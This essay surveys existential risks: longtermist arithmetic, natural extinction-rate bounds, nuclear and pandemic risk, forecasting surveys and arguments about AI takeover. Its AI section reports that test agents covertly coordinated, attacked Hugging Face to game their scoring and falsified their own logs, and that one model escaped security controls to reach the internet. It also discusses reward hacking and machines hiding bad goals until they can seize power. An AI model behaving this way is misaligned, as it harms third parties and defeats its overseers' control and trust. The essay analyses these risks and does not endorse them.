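(2 × 10^-14) × ∫ (value of civilisation in year *t*) × *e*^(−*rt*) *dt*.

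Tarsney values life on Earth at 6 billion years of healthy life per year. If people never leave Earth, the integral is 6 billion ÷ *r*, and the second option does more good only if *r* is below about 1 in 80 million a year. But if they begin settling the stars in a thousand years, travelling in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, civilisation grows with the cube of time. If each settled star is worth a twentieth as much as the Earth, *r* only has to be below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3 per cent a century. At that rate, the effect has a half-life of about 5,000 years.

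Thorstad thinks settlers would spend about a thousand years building up each new world before moving on. He assumes stars are about five light years apart, so civilisation would expand at only 0.5 per cent of the speed of light. At that speed, the limit falls to about 0.15 per cent a century.

Longtermists can reply that Tarsney's estimate of what money can do is very cautious. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 million spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe this century by 1 in 100 million, 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. At that rate, the spending does more good than bednets even in Thorstad's simple model, where nobody settles space and the risk stays at 1 in 6.

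Uncertainty about *r* also favours the second option. If civilisation expands as Tarsney imagines, dividing *r* by ten makes that option about 10,000 times more valuable. A 1 per cent chance that *r* is a tenth of the break-even level therefore makes it about a hundred times better than the first. Tarsney concludes that longtermism holds up well if people simply maximise expected value, but that it may then depend on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. In this example, the chance that $1 million both saves humanity and leads to the longer future is about 2 in 10^16, which is below even Monton's threshold.

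## How likely a global catastrophe is

Thorstad and his opponents disagree about what a high risk of catastrophe implies, but all their calculations depend on an estimate of that risk. Some estimates have far more evidence than others. Humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for their whole history and with nuclear weapons for about eighty years, but they have no experience with superintelligence.

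### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to work out how high the natural risk could be. If the chance of natural extinction is *μ* every year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). Fossils show that humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. The three researchers asked what value of *μ* would have made surviving that long a one-in-a-million fluke:

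*e*^(−200,000*μ*) = 1/1,000,000

*μ* = 13.8 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year.

At any higher rate, our survival would have been even less likely. A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year would have given humans a 1 in 10 chance of surviving to the present. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate that gives the same chance falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. This is close to Ord's figure for all natural risks.

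One in a million is the chance of surviving this long at that rate, not the chance that the rate is that high. Calculating the latter also requires a prior view about which rates are plausible, but few people could defend a prior strong enough to outweigh odds of a million to one.

A more serious objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, every species that studies its own past will find that it has survived for at least 200,000 years, however dangerous its planet is.

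Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the effect is small as long as science can sometimes arrive early. Suppose extinction usually comes within 1,000 years, while science appears by chance and takes a million years on average. Nearly all such species die out before they have any scientists. In the few that don't, science arrived unusually early, so their scientists typically look back on about 1,000 years of history. A species with a 200,000-year history therefore has good evidence that its planet is fairly safe. In this model, accounting for the objection raises the strictest limit by at most about a fifth, to roughly 1 in 12,000 a year.

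The reply fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because then anyone who looks will find a long past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so perhaps science could also have come much sooner. They also check the limit against other species, whose survival has little to do with whether we are here to study them. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and mammal species typically die out at rates well below the limit.

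The limit applies only to dangers that are no worse today than in the past. In their review of the evidence, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the limit ignores the fragility of modern civilisation. For example, a government could mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack, and a disease that once would have died out in one valley can now spread by plane. Still, modern conditions would have to raise the yearly risk of extinction from a natural disease to at least 14 times the strictest limit for it to reach 1 in 1,000.

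Natural disasters that kill many people without causing extinction are much more common. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, and the diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90 per cent of the people already living there.

### Nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several have come close. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes a count of 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, which is about one close call every three years.

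If each close call had a 1 in 10 chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through all 21 without one would have been 0.9^21, or about 11 per cent. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, it would have been 81 per cent. So the record is some evidence against a 1 in 10 chance, but we can't use it to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

People who know the subject well also disagree. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one out of three and even". In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and tests predictions, surveyed 151 nuclear experts and skilled forecasters. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, or about 1 in 400 a year, and thought a set of policies could halve that risk.

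The death toll of a nuclear war would depend mainly on smoke. Burning cities could send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun for years and ruin harvests, which scientists call a nuclear winter. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a dispute between two teams of modellers over how severe this would be, which no experiment can safely settle. Xia and colleagues estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues expect the fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, so the famine would be milder.

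Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with other threats. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would end in extinction, a figure for which nobody has evidence. On that assumption and the lower of Kennedy's odds, the risk of extinction in 1962 was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their strictest limit on natural risk. But if the same fraction of the catastrophes that the surveyed experts had in mind would end in extinction, the yearly risk is only about 1 in 400,000, well below that limit.

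### Engineered pandemics

There is even less of a record for human-caused pandemics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if language models could match leading specialists on certain laboratory problems.

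An epidemic of that size would be a disaster, but it would kill only about one person in 80,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe two ways an epidemic could bring down civilisation. In the "wildfire" scenario, a disease spreads so fast that food, water, power and policing break down. In the "stealth" scenario, it infects most of humanity before anyone has symptoms. Both would probably require someone to modify a germ and release it, by accident or on purpose. Few groups want to cause destruction on this scale, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out attacks with nerve agents. As biotechnology gets cheaper, such a group would need less money and skill.

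Extinction is much harder to cause, because a disease would have to reach almost everyone, including people on remote islands, and either kill nearly all of them or make them infertile. Mirror bacteria may be the most worrying candidate. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on creating them, because the bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

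Little is known about how likely a global catastrophe is, and published estimates differ widely. Greaves and MacAskill use an average estimate of 1 in 22,000 for extinction from a pandemic over a century. Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic is 1 in 30, more than 700 times higher. Ord counts permanent collapse as well as extinction, but this explains much of the gap only if collapse is far more likely than extinction.

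### Climate change

The planet is already warming, but how far it will warm and what will follow are uncertain. Scientists now think the most extreme warming is less likely than they once did, as Ord noted in 2024, but they haven't ruled it out. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention a model in which carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, and a common type of cloud breaks up. Losing those clouds would add another 8°C, though the modellers stress how uncertain the result is.

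Worse droughts, floods, heatwaves and famines could kill many people without coming close to killing everyone. Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future* reports an estimate that limiting warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save 1.89 billion years of healthy life by 2100. That is an average of about twelve weeks for each person alive today.

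Ord and MacAskill both think the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored" and that warming makes other threats worse. These views are compatible, because a lack of research is a reason to study the worst cases more without being evidence that the risk is high.

Kemp and his colleagues argue more convincingly that dangers can combine. The asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs struck a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions. A nuclear war during a pandemic, in a century of failing harvests, could likewise do harm that none of the three would do alone. Most of these estimates treat each danger separately, so they can miss this combined effect.

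### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When there are no past cases to count, researchers can ask people for forecasts. The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, the tournament had 169 forecasters. Of these, 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and 80 were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting the near future.

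A catastrophe meant that at least 10 per cent of all people died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 9 per cent chance of a catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The research director, Ezra Karger, discusses the definitions in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

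Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4 per cent against 2.13), but that AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38 per cent, while AI specialists put it at 3 per cent.

Participants made forecasts alone at first and then in teams, where they had incentives to share their best arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few of them changed their minds. Perhaps neither the experts nor the skilled forecasters had a good reason to defer to the other group. People who already fear a danger are more likely to become experts on it, and skill at predicting next year's elections may not help with predicting events in 2100.

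Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and they show that both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median superforecaster thought that an AI would first reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert said 2030. AI systems did it in July 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that the groups also underestimated the danger, but the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI when they assumed that AI would become as capable as people, or transform the economy, by 2070.

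The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Again, neither side changed its estimate much. But the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the danger will come.

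### Forecasts made in 2026

The institute's regular panel of AI experts answered similar questions in May and June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they consider two possible worlds. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of all people within five years:

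| | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent, so AI would account for about two-thirds of that risk.

These figures are far lower than those in *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030. But in that paper a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, while the institute's panel defined it as more than 800 million deaths.

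AI systems now make such forecasts too. In September 2026, the economist Tim Harford described the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes. They put the chance that it will cause the death of a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. They estimate an 8.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050.

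According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well that skill carries over to more unusual questions. About a year earlier, they did much worse on "if" questions like the ones in the table. They have also learned from human writing, so their agreement with human forecasters may not be independent evidence.

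Prominent individuals often give much higher numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts it above 10 per cent, and reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, puts the chance of a "civilizational catastrophe" at 10 to 25 per cent. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, calls an AI takeover something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

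Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, because Christiano's depends on people taking few precautions, and a takeover might not kill everyone. The deadlines also change as people repeat the numbers. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes its forecast to a researcher at Anthropic. If this is Hubinger's forecast, the article shortened its deadline from a decade to about four years.

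Larger surveys have a similar problem with wording. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more, depending on the wording of the question. People with a firm view of the probability would be less sensitive to the phrasing.

### Numbers that nobody can check

We can test a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains when she gives a 10 per cent chance of rain. Forecasts of extinction don't allow this. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. If humanity is still here in ten years, the first had given that result a 90 per cent chance and the second 99.9 per cent, so survival favours the second by only

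99.9 ÷ 90 = 1.11.

Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now give the second about a 53 per cent chance of having been right. If humanity dies out instead, nobody will be left to check the forecasts.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to test, which is one reason the Automatic AI Risks Outlook includes them. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. We will eventually learn which group was closer, but someone who predicts accidents well may still have no idea whether AI could kill everyone.

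The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reposted in 2026, that governments should not rely on such numbers at all. If they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, people would rightly ask for evidence. A government that restricts people's freedom has to explain why, and a forecaster's hunch is not an adequate reason. They object that nobody has validated a method for forecasting this particular risk. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's panel.

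They are right that a number alone can't justify a costly law, but a government that decides to do nothing is also relying on an unvalidated guess that the risk is low. The philosopher Carissa Véliz runs into the same difficulty. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and in her book she writes that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". Yet she thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth. If we are clueless, it is hard to see how she can tell. She could answer that we should presume unprecedented disasters to be unlikely, but that is itself a claim about probability.

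Some decisions don't require a precise estimate of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill's case for AI safety assumes a risk of only 0.1 per cent this century. Even the median sceptic in the institute's study put the risk slightly higher, so the forecasts do little to undermine the case.

### The Doomsday Clock and the 17 threats

In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, citing nuclear weapons, climate change and emerging technologies. The board that sets the clock uses it to express its judgement of how much danger the world is in. The seconds don't correspond to a probability or a date, so the clock can't be scored as a forecast.

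A prediction that turns out wrong may still be useful as a warning. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes a conference in Vienna on 13 November 2026. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that the human population would become infinite on that day. They had plenty of data, but they assumed that growth would keep accelerating. Other predictions turn out wrong because people heed them. Scientists' fears for the ozone layer led governments to act, and the layer is recovering. A warning that works can look like a false alarm afterwards, so counting the disasters that never happened is a poor way to judge how good the warnings were.

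The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health identified 17 threats but found a risk of extinction in only two, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. The commission considers both unlikely. It presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. To qualify, a threat had to be likely to cause the loss of more than a billion years of healthy life worldwide by 2100, and people had to be able to reduce it. The list therefore includes smoking, obesity and high blood pressure. Many news outlets described the 17 as threats to humanity's future, and some readers may have taken all of them for existential risks.

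The commission estimates that malicious AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, roughly the same as obesity. That is about fifteen months for each person alive today. The figure for obesity rests on far better data, since no malicious use of AI has yet done harm on a global scale. Counting healthy years lost by 2100 is also a poor way to measure extinction, because it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Someone who thinks those lives matter would rank the two threats very differently, even if she accepted every number in the report.

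## Whether advanced AI could end human control of the future

People who disagree sharply about the chance of an AI catastrophe have mostly read the same arguments. Many students first meet them in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), whose main argument has five premises:

1. Machines could become far more intelligent than people, perhaps very quickly once they can improve themselves.
2. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a brilliant machine could have almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
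3. Most goals give a machine reasons to gather resources, resist being shut down and stop anyone from changing its goals. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
4. A machine with bad goals may behave well while people can still stop it, and seize power only when they can't.
5. The first machine to pull ahead could gain a lead that nobody can overcome.

In Bostrom's best-known example, a company tells such a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. People might switch the machine off, and they use land and metal that could be used to make paperclips, so it has reason to take over even without any hostility toward them. It cooperates until it is strong enough to do so. If the premises are true, people may have only one chance to get the machine's goals right.

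### Carlsmith's estimate

The argument shows how a catastrophe could happen but not how likely it is. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate this likelihood. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He gives the probability that each premise of his argument will be true by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones are.

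| Premise | Chance, given the earlier ones | Chance of all so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
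| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. His lowest and highest guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he says his central estimate depended partly on his mood. He also warns that a long list of premises can make a conclusion look too unlikely, because each added premise lowers the product of their probabilities.

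Someone who now thinks people can build such systems and have strong incentives to do so can replace the first two figures with 100 per cent. The product of the other four is almost 10 per cent.

Unlike Bostrom's argument, Carlsmith's doesn't depend on a sudden leap in intelligence or on one machine dominating the world, since many AI systems could each take some power.

### A more certain version

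Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more pessimistic. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost literally. Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, but nobody chooses the resulting goals or can reliably identify them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar provides energy, only for people to use their intelligence to invent sweeteners that provide none. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise pursue things that only resembled good behaviour during training, and that the world it made would have no place for people. They want governments to ban the technology worldwide.

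If people can build such systems and want to, Carlsmith's figures for his last four premises give a chance of existential catastrophe of almost 10 per cent. Someone who gives each of those premises 95 per cent gets 81 per cent. So most of the disagreement is about how hard it is to make these systems safe and whether people could contain the failures.

The comparison with evolution gives some support to the pessimists, but AI developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and try again. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the popular warning that people could end up like chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a cleverer species. Unlike chimpanzees, which did nothing to steer human evolution, people control much of how they build AI, though he adds that this control may not be enough.

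### Losing control slowly

People could also lose control without any machine trying to take it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental progress in AI could wear away human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Governments have usually had to take some account of their citizens because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A ruler who can pay his army with oil money needs them less. If machines did nearly all the work and fighting, every government could likewise depend less on its citizens.

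This argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's last three premises. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, people as a whole could still lose their influence, because a firm that kept slower human workers would lose business to one that replaced them with AI.

Economic usefulness isn't the only source of influence, however. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, own property and often get their way. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners depend on institutions run by people who expect to grow old themselves, and that machines would have no such reason to look after us.

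*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts, which it says all assume that AI advances without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI or leave too few customers to pay for its next generation. But if human influence declined slowly enough, most voters might never think it was time to act.

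### How fast machines are improving

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but questions whether they would then far surpass it. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Even steady exponential growth is much slower. A quantity that doubles every two years, for example, takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Fast growth can also slow down, as population growth did after von Foerster's forecast.

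One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. Every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put vastly more people and money into research as its productivity fell eighteen-fold.

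Better machines could also do the extra research, but AI could take over research completely without causing an explosion. Suppose each doubling of a machine's ability also doubles the speed of research, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so growth accelerates. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so growth slows down.

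The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. That length was about one hour for a leading model of early 2025 and at least 16 hours for one that METR evaluated in March 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* uses the older estimate that the length doubles every seven months, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says it doubles roughly every four. At the faster rate, models would progress from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones, or about 160 hours of work, in a little over a year.

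AI systems are also doing a growing share of the work of building AI. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, the company said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to rate who was leading. Anthropic also says that AI can't yet design its own successor without people, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable.

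There is also good evidence from the same period against rapid acceleration. Writing code is only part of research, so if it takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, she works at most twice as fast. Noahpinion reports that Anthropic's models now beat people at a task that involves speeding up AI training, when both are given the same amount of time. The evidence is less clear for research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

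AI is especially useful when a computer can check the answer. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, one of Anthropic's models designed quantum circuits by repeatedly proposing a design and getting a score from an automated evaluator, with no human input between rounds. Some designs were at least ten times more efficient than published ones. AI has done worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

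If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, overall progress should be getting faster too. Epoch AI, which tracks the field, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier estimate, using data up to the end of 2025, was about 15. The index therefore shows no sign of acceleration in the months when Anthropic says Claude took over a quarter of its research, although any effect might take longer to appear.

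This evidence makes it more likely that machines will match people at most mental work, which supports Carlsmith's first two premises and the more modest claim in Bostrom's first. It gives little support to that premise's further claim, that machines would then far surpass people within months. A model that can complete tasks a thousand times as long isn't a thousand times as intelligent, and even a four-month doubling time is ordinary exponential growth.

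### Whether machines would seek power

Bostrom's second premise is about what is possible in principle. Carlsmith, who credits the point to Chalmers, notes that very intelligent systems could still tend to have similar goals in practice. But he doubts that they would converge on good goals just because they are right. For example, if you train a machine to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it start trying to win, or to reduce poverty.

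The third premise is more controversial. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks its supporters fail to distinguish three claims: that power would help machines achieve many different goals, that many machines would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. In his view, only the third claim leads to catastrophe, and the first two don't establish it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He made a similar complaint about Carlsmith's report in his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*.

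People who fear that machines would lack such scruples often point to training that went wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that their mistakes were far too small to support the third claim. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no, on the grounds that the aim was to save lives.

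There are also mathematical arguments for the third premise. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that, in a simplified model, most possible goals favour keeping options open, and a machine that has been shut down has no options. Thorstad says this doesn't establish the premise either, because a machine could prefer to keep running without being willing to disempower humanity to do so.

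Thorstad's test shows that the model can identify what people think is wrong, but not how a model will behave during a long task when bad behaviour would help. An incident in July 2026 gives better evidence about that.

OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, and some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to work alone found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test was scored so they could pass without solving the task. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned work.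 Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

The investigation was limited because its three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often-unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, an online discussion of the report, includes a complaint that these terms were too restrictive.

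The incident supports the first two of Thorstad's three claims. Hundreds of agents sought information, allies and access that nobody had given them, just to pass a test. The incident also weakens his argument that language models understand morality too well to exploit a badly specified goal. The third claim remains unsupported. The agents were trying to improve their score and showed no sign of trying to rule anyone, and at least one called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

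The fourth premise, that a machine may behave well until it no longer needs to, gets less support. The agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own behaviour because they wrongly believed the scoring system would read those records. METR found successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. But these agents misbehaved almost at once, while Bostrom's machine would wait for years if necessary. Carlsmith points out that this kind of deception requires a system to care about what happens after its release, to gain enough from being released, and to escape detection by people looking for it. He doesn't know how common that combination will be.

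Evidence against this premise is hard to find, because a safe machine and a dangerous one that was waiting to act would both behave well. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of safety, but it isn't a reason to think the machine is dangerous.

### Whether people could correct a failure

The fifth premise depends heavily on the first. If ability doubles every two years, a developer with a six-month lead has a system about 19 per cent more capable than its nearest rival's. If ability doubles every four months, the leader's system is almost three times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. Without very fast growth, a short lead is unlikely to be decisive, and other developers' systems could help to contain a dangerous one.

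Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to using forecasts of AI catastrophe in policy, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will transform the world slowly, as electricity did. They expect hospitals and banks to be slow to trust AI with decisions that could do great harm, just as factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. They also think people can deal with AI's dangers much as they do with those of other technologies. The Hugging Face attack may be consistent with this view. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, allows that recent hacks might show industry-wide negligence rather than a technology nobody can control, and negligence is a problem that companies know how to fix.

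Slow adoption protects people only from AI systems that can't do harm until someone adopts them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a developer's own test, and Hugging Face had no say in it.

Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come before any catastrophe, and thinks they could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. After several nuclear accidents, for instance, countries such as the United States built fewer reactors. But he says this process could fail, for example if AI improves too fast for people to learn from experience, or if careful developers lose out to reckless ones. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

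Developers responded. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

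On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and governments to seek a global agreement. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own.

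Governments were less keen. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. Their reluctance matters because a pause by one company or country may only change who develops advanced AI first.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. He wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If AI's abilities double every four months, six weeks is about a third of the time one doubling takes. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects at the company continued.

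Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't confirm the delay because they never saw the original training date. Anthropic had also listed its shares eleven days earlier, and a warning that its product may be too powerful also advertises the product. Other critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would keep out competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts careful companies can make AI safe without explaining why he believes it.

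Executives' warnings are weak evidence about the risk, whatever their motives. The pauses are better evidence, because they show that developers can still stop their own systems and will sometimes do so even when it sets them back. That counts against the idea that any present system has a decisive lead. The pauses don't show that people could stop a much more capable system, or that every developer would try.

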